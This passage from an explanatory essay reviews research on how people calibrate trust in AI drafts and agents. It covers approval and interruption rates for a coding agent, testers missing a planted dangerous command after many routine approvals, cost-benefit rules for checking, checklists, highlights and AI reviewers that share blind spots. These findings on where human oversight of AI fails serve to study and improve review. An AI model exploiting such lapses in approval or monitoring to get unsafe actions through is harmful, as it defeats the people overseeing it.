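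Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. They would win 50 cents if their written instructions produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price for each task, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Participants could lose money by bidding more than the chance was worth, or miss a good deal by bidding less.

The table compares the average bids with the tool's value to someone who cares only about average winnings and expects it to succeed as often as it did in the demonstrations.

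| Errors in ten demonstrations | Expected winnings | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

People bid less after seeing more errors, so they did learn from what they had seen. But the bids fell by only 6 cents, while the expected winnings fell by 20 cents. People who had seen one error bid far less than the tool seemed to be worth, and those who had seen five bid close to what it seemed to be worth. Regardless of the tool's record, some may have bid less because they disliked the risk or doubted that they could write good instructions.

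People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard diagrams bid 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, people marked it down slightly more after errors on easy diagrams.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange failures as long as they know where to expect them. For example, people trust a calculator's sums even though it can't write a sentence. In this experiment, the errors fell neatly among either the simple diagrams or the complex ones, and participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, so the two patterns were probably about equally easy to notice. The experiment did not vary how clear the pattern was, so it did not test this explanation.

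These modest reductions are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people forgive a human's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's. Anthis and colleagues could not test this directly because they had no human advisor for comparison.

Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues did compare AI with human advisors, and its results partly fit the earlier finding. Reliance on the AI fell from 90% when its record was perfect to 55% when it had been right half the time. For human advisors, it fell only from 51% to 45%. Errors therefore reduced reliance on the AI more, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict. But people did not avoid the AI. Their reliance on it started so high that an AI with a mediocre record persuaded them about as often as a person with a perfect one.

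The difference may also have arisen because the human advisors often explained themselves badly. Even when they were arguing for the right answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, so a good record may have done little for them.

### Calibration or habit?

Hour-long experiments can't show what people learn over months of use. The best evidence comes from programmers who use coding agents, because the software records whether they approve each action or stop the agent partway. Anthropic analysed such records from Claude Code, its coding agent, in early 2026. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of that study, new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to more than 40% as they gained experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*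 reports that the higher figure is for users with roughly 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The two changes make sense together because someone asked to approve each step can refuse a bad one, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch and step in.

This could be calibration, since users may have learned which tasks the agent handles well, let it run on those and interrupted it when it strayed. But the records don't show whether people approved the right actions or interrupted at the right moments. Approval rates alone can't show this, just as acceptance rates couldn't distinguish Ana from Ben, who each accepted 80 drafts in 100 although only Ana could tell the good ones from the bad.

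People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if nobody's behaviour changed. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints text from the study, includes Anthropic's further caution that part of the change may come from users discovering the settings and choosing the ones they prefer. By default, the agent asks for approval of each action.

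Knowing the subject may help more than time spent with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026, using Claude to rate how well users understood their task. On average, the agent took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert and about five per instruction from a novice. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users still ended in a success confirmed by tests or other evidence, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

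Experts can often spot errors themselves, so they need less outside feedback. That would explain how they can delegate more and still recover from errors. However, Claude rated users' expertise partly by what they asked it to check and by whether they corrected it or it corrected them. People who caught errors were therefore more likely to be rated as experts, so some of the link between expertise and recovery comes from how expertise was measured. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting the assistant's arguments, but few of them claimed advanced knowledge, and self-ratings are a poor test of expertise.

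The evidence that people approve out of habit is stronger when they approve many small actions in a row. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. They evidently don't approve everything by reflex. A high approval rate for single actions might be well calibrated, since most commands are routine and safe.

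To test whether people would catch an unsafe permission request, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic alternative to human approval, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, and those who had answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Software developer Simon Willison still finds the general point convincing and writes that "confirmation fatigue is real".

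If the drop reflects habit, it came from accurate but incomplete experience. After 50 harmless requests, a tester had good evidence that nearly all requests were harmless, but had not seen a harmful one. Similarly, a long run of good drafts in everyday use could give people good evidence that nearly all drafts are good without showing them a bad one.

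## How much checking does a known failure rate justify?

A check is worth making when the average loss it prevents is greater than its cost. To work this out for one kind of error, a user needs four numbers:

- p is the chance that the error is present.
- d is the detection rate of the check, counting only errors that the reviewer both finds and corrects.
- L is the loss if the error gets out.
- c is the cost of the check, which is mostly the reviewer's time.

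The error is present with probability p, and if it is present, the check removes it with probability d. The check therefore saves p × d × L on average, and it is worth doing when this is more than c. The table applies the rule to two cases with invented numbers.

| | Legal citation | Awkward phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (p) | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Detection rate (d) | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Loss if it gets out (L) | $10,000 | $5 |
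| Value of the check (p × d × L) | $190 | $0.75 |
| Cost of the check (c) | $10 | $10 |

Only the citation is worth checking, even though awkward phrasing is 15 times as common as citation errors. The citation check would still be worthwhile unless the error rate fell below about one in 950 (10 ÷ (0.95 × 10,000)).

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38% of participants said they always verify what an AI tells them, 51% said they verify selectively and 11% said they never do. A quarter said their checking depends on the consequences of an error.

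The rule leaves out false alarms, which matter most when errors are rare. Suppose an automated checker catches 95% of bad citations but also flags 5% of good ones. In 1,000 citations, 20 of them bad, it will flag 19 bad ones and 49 good ones, and someone has to check all 68. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of automated citation checkers, found that a language model can check a citation for a few cents. It concluded that such checks are worthwhile mainly where bad citations are common or where a person can filter out the false alarms.

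### Small rates in long documents

Small error rates add up in a brief with 20 citations, as they did in the clinical note with 20 statements. If each citation has a 2% chance of being wrong, about one brief in three will contain at least one bad citation (1 − 0.98^20 = 33%). Checking all 20 costs $200 and cuts that chance to about 2%. Even if a court imposes the same $10,000 penalty for one bad citation as for five, the checks reduce the average penalty by about $3,100.

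This calculation assumes errors are independent. If an AI tends to invent several citations in one brief and none in most others, fewer briefs will contain an error than calculated, but a lawyer who finds one bad citation has a strong reason to check the rest of that brief more carefully.

Small error rates also add up across documents. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications it receives. The agency then approves 50% more harmful applications. An office that drafts more letters because drafting has become easy could also send out more errors, even if its error rate falls.

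### What a passed review proves

Suppose 20% of drafts are wrong and review finds a third of the errors, about as many as the doctors answering patients caught. Out of 300 drafts, 60 are wrong. The reviewer stops 20 of them and passes the other 40, along with all 240 sound drafts. Of the 280 drafts that pass, 40 are wrong, so review has lowered the chance of an error only from 20% to 14%.

In general, a share p(1 − d) of all drafts are wrong and pass, while a share pd are wrong and get stopped, which leaves 1 − pd that pass. The chance that a passed draft is wrong is therefore

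p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If the reviewer corrects the 20 faulty drafts and sends them as well, 40 of the 300 drafts sent are wrong, or p(1 − d) = 13%.

The formula assumes that each draft is either right or wrong, that the reviewer never rejects a correct draft, and that every error is equally easy to catch. The last two assumptions fail in real reviews. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some AI ratings of teaching videos and had experts review the ratings. The experts objected to 10% of the correct ratings, 29% of those off by two points, and 55% of those off by four. Since reviewers catch the easy errors first, the errors left after one reading tend to be hard ones, and a second reading of the same kind will probably catch a smaller share of them.

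### How long to keep checking

A reviewer can also choose to read for two minutes or for twenty. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models that choice mathematically. In his main example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one. The error takes ten minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it and 600 minutes to fix later if the reviewer misses it, so finding it saves 590 minutes.

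Each minute, the reviewer has roughly a one in five chance of finding an error that is present. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that an error remains, times 1/5, times 590 minutes, exceeds one minute, which is true until that chance falls to 5/590, or 0.85%. The table shows the best checking time for different error rates.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an error afterwards |
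|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

When the AI improves from 20% wrong to 2% wrong, a sensible reviewer saves more than 11 minutes per draft, but the finished work has the same error rate. It improves only once the AI is good enough that checking is no longer worth the time. The exact figures depend on how detection improves with checking time, which nobody has measured for people reading drafts.

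In this model, trusting an AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. A reviewer who underestimates the error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra missed errors come back. This applies when more than 8.5% of drafts are wrong. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only about seven minutes.

Lijo tested the effect of too much trust using AI reviewers instead of people. He gave them briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When he told them the true rate, no wrong figure got through, but when he told them the rate was 3%, a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs.

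A user also needs evidence that the error rate is low enough to skip review. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts of that kind and find no errors. For the legal citations, where the break-even rate is one in 950, they would have to check about 2,850 citations without finding an error.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

So far p and d have been separate numbers, but in practice a change in one can change the other. People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%.

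*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches where targets were rare, usually present 2% to 5% of the time, and searches where they were present about half the time. It reports that rarity alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say one was there, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists showed no detectable advantage over novices. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

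Attention seems to matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

Telling reviewers the error rate may not help. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* describes an experiment in which Lau and Huang told people that targets would be frequent or rare, regardless of which was true. The number of errors depended on how often targets actually appeared. However, people may not have believed what they were told, and other research has found that expectations also matter. Higher stakes help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found more rare targets when those targets earned a larger reward, but rarity still mattered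 more than reward.

Seeing more targets seems to work better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the displays. When the researchers added displays that contained a T and gave feedback on them, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In later experiments, the added targets helped only if they resembled the real ones. A reviewer who practises on planted wrong dates might therefore get no better at noticing wrong names.

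This evidence comes from pictures, objects, shapes and single letters, not prose. The closest task to document review is probably in *You shall not pass*, where people compared faces with identity documents and made more errors on whichever was rarer, matches or mismatches. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that the effect applies to AI output but doesn't test this experimentally. The effect may be smaller in drafting. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right, and in some tasks it appeared only then. People who review drafts rarely get such feedback. A better AI may well lower its reviewers' detection rate, but nobody knows by how much.

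Even if the effect were as large as it was in the laboratory, it would not cancel the benefit of a better AI. If half of all drafts are wrong and reviewers miss 10% of the errors, 5% of drafts go out wrong. If only 5% of drafts are wrong and reviewers miss 35%, fewer than 2% go out wrong. Each check becomes much less valuable, though, because the reviewer now catches an error in about 3% of drafts instead of 45%.

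Reviewers may also lose skill over time because a reliable AI gives them few errors to practise on. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which the fewer mistakes an AI makes, the more work people have to do without it to stay competent.

### Checking cost as a cause of overreliance

The person who spends time on a check is often not the one who suffers the loss from an error. Suppose a junior lawyer would bear only $100 of the $10,000 loss from a bad citation. The check is worth $1.90 to the lawyer but takes $10 worth of time, so skipping it makes sense even if the lawyer knows the error rate and has calibrated their trust to it.

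In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people respond to how much effort checking takes. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

People accepted more wrong AI suggestions when the mazes were harder. On the hardest mazes, they accepted fewer when the AI also drew its path, since they could see where a wrong path went through a wall. The drawing made no clear difference on easier mazes, which people could solve easily. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and did no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the payment for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody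 accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version.

These explanations always exposed the AI's mistake, whereas a language model may support a wrong answer with equally wrong reasons. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people decide well only when they make the answer easy to verify. For example, a sentence from a trusted biography can confirm where Einstein was born. Highlighted words in a film review show what influenced the AI, but not whether the review is positive overall.

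Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well without the explanations. However, the pattern depends on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations allowed verification.

Passi and colleagues describe a study by Goyal and colleagues in which people agreed with 61% of a language model's wrong answers, but with only 47% when they also saw relevant background facts. In a drafting tool, a link to the exact sentence in the source could help users catch errors in the same way. Some checks will stay slow, however, because confirming that a legal case supports the argument takes much longer than the minute needed to confirm that the case exists.

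Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show mathematically how effort can make it rational to follow an AI that is less accurate than oneself. Someone does best to accept its answer when its chance of being right is at least

own chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one).

If a person working alone would be right 80% of the time, values the effort at 1 cent, and gains 5 cents for a right answer or loses 5 cents for a wrong one, they should accept any AI answer that is at least 70% likely to be right.

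In a test of this idea, 180 people had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images. Participants who earned the same amount for any correct answer accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the image themselves 50.5% of the time. The rate was 19.9% among those who could earn a bonus for solving images on which the AI was unsure, and 13.0% among those who could earn it on every image. But many in the last group chose to "solve" an image and then gave the AI's answer anyway.

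The incentives clearly changed behaviour but had little effect on accuracy, which was 64.3% without a bonus, 65.3% with the targeted bonus and 63.2% with the general one. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, but they are only about a tenth of the usual variation between participants, and groups of 60 are too small to establish a difference of that size.

Paying people to check gets more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose checking a draft costs a reviewer $1 of effort and catches 95% of errors, and the reviewer earns a bonus only if the finished draft is right. If 2% of drafts are wrong, the bonus has to be at least $53 (1 ÷ (0.02 × 0.95)) to make checking worthwhile. If 0.1% are wrong, it has to be more than $1,000, because a reviewer who never checks will collect it 99.9% of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that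 when pay depends only on accuracy, the payment needed grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

### When writing from scratch is cheaper

*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) concludes from interviews with users that AI saves time only if prompting it, then checking and repairing its draft, takes less time than doing the work without it. Some of those users had stopped using AI even for tasks it could do, because checking took too much effort.

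Checking every draft can save time even when most drafts have to be redone. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on realistic professional tasks, reports that experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and 39% of its drafts were better than the expert's own work. If the expert reviews every draft and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average task takes 360 minutes (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404), 11% less than without AI.

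With these times, the expert breaks even when 28% of drafts are good enough to use (113.5 ÷ 404). Below that, writing from scratch is quicker. The threshold is lower if bad drafts need only small repairs, and newer models should exceed it more easily. But even with a perfect AI, the expert would still spend 109 minutes on review unless they had reason to skip it.

For short documents, a larger share of drafts has to be usable, because reading a draft takes almost as long as writing one. If a reply takes two minutes to write and 90 seconds to check, at least 75% of drafts have to be usable to break even. A clinician would have deleted most of the text in the Dartmouth analysis's drafts, so they would have fallen well short of that threshold.

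People can also lose time without noticing it. In a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Lijo notes that they misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. His reanalysis also shows that the average is a poor guide to any single task, since the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

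Fixing errors in an AI draft can also take more time than the draft saved. On the misleading business case, the consultants who used GPT-4 were wrong more often but finished sooner, in 30.9 minutes on average compared with 37.7 for those without AI. Lijo calculated that AI was worth using on that task only if correcting a wrong recommendation would take less than about 49 minutes.

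## Which kinds of structured review catch more errors?

Telling reviewers what kind of error to look for may provide most of the benefit of a checklist. In one experiment, programmers were about eight times as likely to find security flaws when researchers told them to look for them, and adding a checklist did not clearly help further.

Structured review means checking a draft with a fixed procedure instead of just reading it through. Besides checklists, researchers have tried questions that reviewers must answer before accepting a draft, highlights on doubtful passages, a second AI as reviewer, and practice at finding planted errors. Most of the evidence comes from code, quizzes and scientific papers, and little comes from the letters, notes and reports that people draft with AI.

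### Checklists

A checklist breaks a vague task like "review this letter" into specific ones like "compare every date with the original email", so the reviewer knows where to look and when the job is finished. A checklist based on an error log focuses the review on mistakes the AI has made before. For example, *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that AI scribes most often left out a patient's stresses and social circumstances, normal findings, and symptoms the patient described, and suggests that clinicians check these areas first.

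A reviewer can look for fabrications by starting from the draft, but has to start from the source to find omissions. A checklist with questions such as "Does the summary list the patient's allergies?" can reveal some omissions without that step, but only of things that every document of that kind should contain. In one clinic note from the UC Davis pilot, the AI scribe left out what the patient had said about weight loss, fatigue and a change of medicine, an omission the physician rated 4 out of 5 for potential harm. A checklist might have a line for medicines, but to notice the rest, a reviewer would have to remember the visit or check a recording.

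Taylor and colleagues report that physicians took a median of 38 seconds to complete the UC Davis form, which asked about four kinds of error. That excludes the time they spent reading the note. No group reviewed notes without the form, so the pilot doesn't show whether the form helped physicians find more errors. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the plan for a study of AI-written discharge documents, includes a longer form with seven categories of error, but that study will also lack a comparison group.

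Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, did make the comparison, though with code that people had written. They asked 150 developers, most of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review a code change containing two security flaws. One was an error message that revealed sensitive information, and the other was a weak cryptographic algorithm. The developers worked in four groups:

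- The first group received no special instructions.
- The second learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a security flaw.
- The third received the same instructions and a general security checklist.
- The fourth received the same instructions and a shorter checklist that fitted this code and its flaws.

The instruction accounted for the eightfold gain. Neither checklist improved detection significantly beyond that, even though the software warned people about items they had left blank and the shorter list practically described the answer. Many of these developers evidently could recognise the flaws but had not been looking for them. A reviewer who doesn't know what a weak algorithm looks like might get more from a list that explains it.

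This result suggests that a team could start with a one-sentence instruction, such as "check the dates", before designing a form. It also slightly strengthens the case for teaching failure patterns, because the instruction named a category of error and left reviewers to find the examples.

Earlier trials of checklists had mixed results. According to Braz and colleagues, undergraduates with a checklist found more problems in code and raised half as many false alarms in one study, but another study of students found no significant difference. Two experiments with software requirements also found no significant difference in how many defects people caught. These experiments may be the most relevant, because requirements are usually written in prose.

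The best format may depend on the task. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, describes an experiment in which 70 people reviewed simple and complex code with a step-by-step checklist, a plain checklist or neither. With the step-by-step list, inexperienced reviewers found more errors in simple code. The plain list worked better on complex code because it let people choose how to work through it. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of research, reports instead that checklists help with complex reviews but may make people worse at simple ones. A team would learn more by trying its own list on a few drafts with known errors than by following either rule.

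### Does a list narrow attention?

A checklist, like a warning about one failure pattern, could make reviewers overlook whatever it doesn't cover. Wurzel Gonçalves, who ran the experiment with 70 people, similarly suggests that the step-by-step list did worse on complex code because it restricted how reviewers could work.

*First Come First Served* (2022) reports experimental evidence against this worry. Showing reviewers a comment that pointed out one bug did not lead them to search for bugs of that type at the expense of other types. But a single comment steers people less strongly than a form they have to complete. The eightfold gain in Braz's experiment doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns only security flaws and doesn't show whether developers who looked for those flaws missed more of the ordinary bugs.

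A checklist may narrow reviewers' attention to the errors it lists, and how much harm this could do depends on how many errors the list covers. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 errors, and general reading would catch a third of them, or about 33. A checklist covers 40 of the errors, and reviewers who use it catch 80% of those, or 32. If they also catch a third of the other 60, their total is 52. If they miss all of the other 60, their total is 32, almost as many as with general reading. With these invented numbers, the checklist is worth using unless the errors outside it are much more serious. A checklist that covered only 15 errors would be riskier, because reviewers who caught 80% of those and missed the rest would catch only 12.

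Reviewers could protect themselves by reading the whole draft before they open the list, though this requires a second pass. The order of the material may matter too. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* notes that reviewers comment more on files that appear early in a code change. The last pages of a long report may also get less attention, so two reviewers could start at different points.

### Questions before acceptance

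A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an output. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first. In software, it might be a delay before the AI's answer appears or a box in which users justify their decision. In a 2021 experiment on AI-assisted decisions, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that forcing functions reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people tended to dislike the versions that worked best.

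Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the method on AI-assisted writing. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with source material, a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. They planted errors in three of the plans, and the drafts that followed those plans repeated them.

| Task | Error in the plan |
|---|---|
| Write a library notice (warm-up) | None |
| Analyse reviews of an app | A wrong step |
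| Write a persuasive essay | None |
| Reorganise council minutes | A missing step |
| Summarise a news article | Irrelevant steps |

Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready they were to use. What happened next depended on their group:

- The assumptions group (45 people) chose at least one step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed when it included that step.
- The what-if group (50 people) chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
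- A third group (59 people) answered both questions.
- The control group (60 people) just clicked a button to proceed.

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers compared with the planted errors.

The assumptions group had the lowest rates of both overreliance and underreliance. Overreliance was highest in the what-if group, and underreliance was highest in the control group. The only statistically significant difference in these rates was in overreliance between the assumptions and what-if groups, and the reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most. The results show that it worked better than the what-if question, but they don't clearly show that it worked better than no question.

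An appendix makes the results harder to interpret because it reverses the order of the groups. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, accuracy is 33% in the assumptions group, 52% in the control group and 58% in the what-if group. The calculation probably counted wrong judgements instead of right ones, because it also gives higher "accuracy" for the drafts with planted errors, where people did worse. Even if that explains the reversal, the appendix's two tests of the assumptions group against the control group give conflicting results (p = 0.002 and p = 0.33).

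The questions did not significantly increase the overall workload people reported. Those who answered both questions found the procedure more helpful than those who answered one, but they did no better at judging the drafts. Users' preferences are therefore a poor basis for choosing a review step.

In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions often prompted participants to return to source material they had skimmed or ignored, which may be the most useful effect such questions can have. All the planted errors were in the plan, where both questions directed people's attention. A question about the plan might not help a nurse notice a wrong dose in an otherwise well-organised note.

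### Disclaimers, highlights and sources

A disclaimer takes almost no effort to add. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, it was also the only measure that improved people's use of the advice, and it did so only on the law school admission questions. The table gives the results for those questions when the AI's advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| What people saw | Followed bad advice | Ignored good advice |
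|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 34% |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Advice that only implied the answer | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and implied answers reduced overreliance more than the disclaimer did, but people who saw either one took longer and appeared to ignore more good advice. Those who saw highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

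The disclaimer's benefit is uncertain. The improvement was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers tested three measures on two tasks. Each person also saw the warning only a few times. Most chatbots display a warning that never changes, which Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing.

Highlighting had better results in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026). Twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents. They saw an AI answer that might contain errors and could click a button to open the documents. GPT-5 had compared each sentence of the answer with the documents and labelled it supported, contradicted or impossible to confirm.

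| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One colour for all suspect sentences | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Different colours and a short explanation | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting helped, and the differences among them could be due to chance. Using two colours instead of one added about 11% to the time people took. Participants ranked the display with explanations as the most useful, although it did not improve their scores more than the other two did. They also seemed to open the documents less often when they had explanations (9 times per 20 answers, compared with 12 for the two colours alone). The evidence for that difference is weak, but some participants said the explanations saved them effort or let them answer immediately.

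The highlights may have worked better here than in Bo's experiment because they were based on different information. Bo and colleagues marked words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. But a model can assign low probabilities to words in a true statement because it could be phrased in other ways, and it can assign high probabilities to every word in a false statement. Kamei and colleagues marked sentences that did not match the documents, which is much closer to what a reviewer wants to know.

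*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty in parts of a text, describes the same weakness in another common technique. That technique has a model answer several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of doubt. If the model repeats a false claim every time, the claim looks safe, and a reader may wrongly assume that someone has checked the unmarked text.

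Kamei's main experiment could not test that danger because the highlighting was almost perfect. GPT-5 flagged all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. It had also written the test material, which may have made the errors easier for it to find. In a follow-up, the researchers reversed the labels on 10 of 20 additional answers. Accuracy was 79% on the questions with reversed labels and 90% on the others. The two sets contained different questions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Still, a tool that highlights the wrong sentences could plausibly cancel the benefit.

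Links to sources, which reduced reliance on wrong answers in an earlier experiment, avoid this problem. But they help only if readers open them, and even Kamei's participants, who had little else to do, did not open the documents for every answer. To catch omissions, the reader would need links from each important part of the source to the place where the draft covers it.

### A second AI as reviewer

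A second AI can read a long document for a few cents and doesn't get tired. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test how many such reviewers would catch. The models found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he made the test harder, partly by deleting important information, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

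The table shows some of the results for models and commercial tools that he ran between March and June 2026.

| Reviewer | Planted errors caught | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink (commercial tool) | 57 | 305 | About $50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial tool) | 30 | 125 | Subscription |

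Together, the systems caught 93 errors. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems. Litvak used another AI to decide whether a comment matched a planted error and checked only some of its decisions by hand, so small differences between systems mean little.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about registering its plans in advance and reporting every measure. Without them, readers can't rule out that the authors reported only the results that suited them. A simple checklist with the question "Does the paper say that it reports all its measures?" would have exposed the gap, so checklists and AI reviewers may work well together.

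Giving an AI the source doesn't fully solve the problem. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models saw both an original document and a version with parts removed, and did badly at identifying what was missing. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

The price of a few cents also doesn't include the time someone spends reading the comments. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, of which roughly seven identified planted errors. Some of the others may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked. At one minute per comment, reading them would take about 50 minutes per paper.

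*To Err Is Human* (2025) measured false alarms by having researchers check 316 possible mistakes that an AI had found in 60 published AI papers. They confirmed 263 (83%). In a separate test, the AI found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, so a person who read only the passages it flagged would still miss many errors. It did better with formulas (67%) than with text (56%) or cross-references (54%). It made only about five comments per paper, so an AI reviewer need not overwhelm its users with comments.

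Adding AI reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the draft. Suppose an AI's drafts contain 100 errors, and a second AI catches 80% of the errors it wouldn't make itself but none of those it would. If the second AI would make 10 of the 100 errors itself, it catches 72, but if it would make 50 of them, it catches only 40.

All 11 systems in Litvak's main table missed the same seven of 100 errors. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing any one error would have been about one in 6,500, and there would probably have been no errors that they all missed. Some errors were hard for every system, so counting the reviewers overstates the protection they give.

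Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They cite earlier findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than expected from their error rates. Using a second AI from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check.

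Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair of models' answers compressed together as computer files. Texts that share patterns compress into less space together, so poor compression suggests that two models write differently. The researchers adjusted for the length of the answers and the characters in them, then gave the models ten sets of test questions.

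Pairs of models whose writing differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers, even after accounting for the models' ability and how similar their answers were in meaning. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22, but it was negative on all ten sets. When groups of five models voted, the groups with the most diverse writing gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

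The models in this study answered test questions rather than reviewing each other's drafts, so the benefit for review is uncertain. An organisation that has drafts with their errors marked could test directly which second model catches the errors its drafting AI makes. A model with a mediocre overall score might be the better choice if it catches those errors.

### Training with planted errors

Trainee doctors increasingly edit AI-written notes before they have had much practice writing their own. In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) cite a study in which AI scribes saved resident physicians 94 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time, compared with an average of 13 minutes for all users, which gives residents a strong reason to adopt them. But when Raka and colleagues looked at public information from 25 leading American medical schools in May 2026, they found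 no curriculum that specifically covered AI scribes.

They propose to teach note review as four skills, mostly through simulated visits.

| Skill | Exercise | Measure |
|---|---|---|
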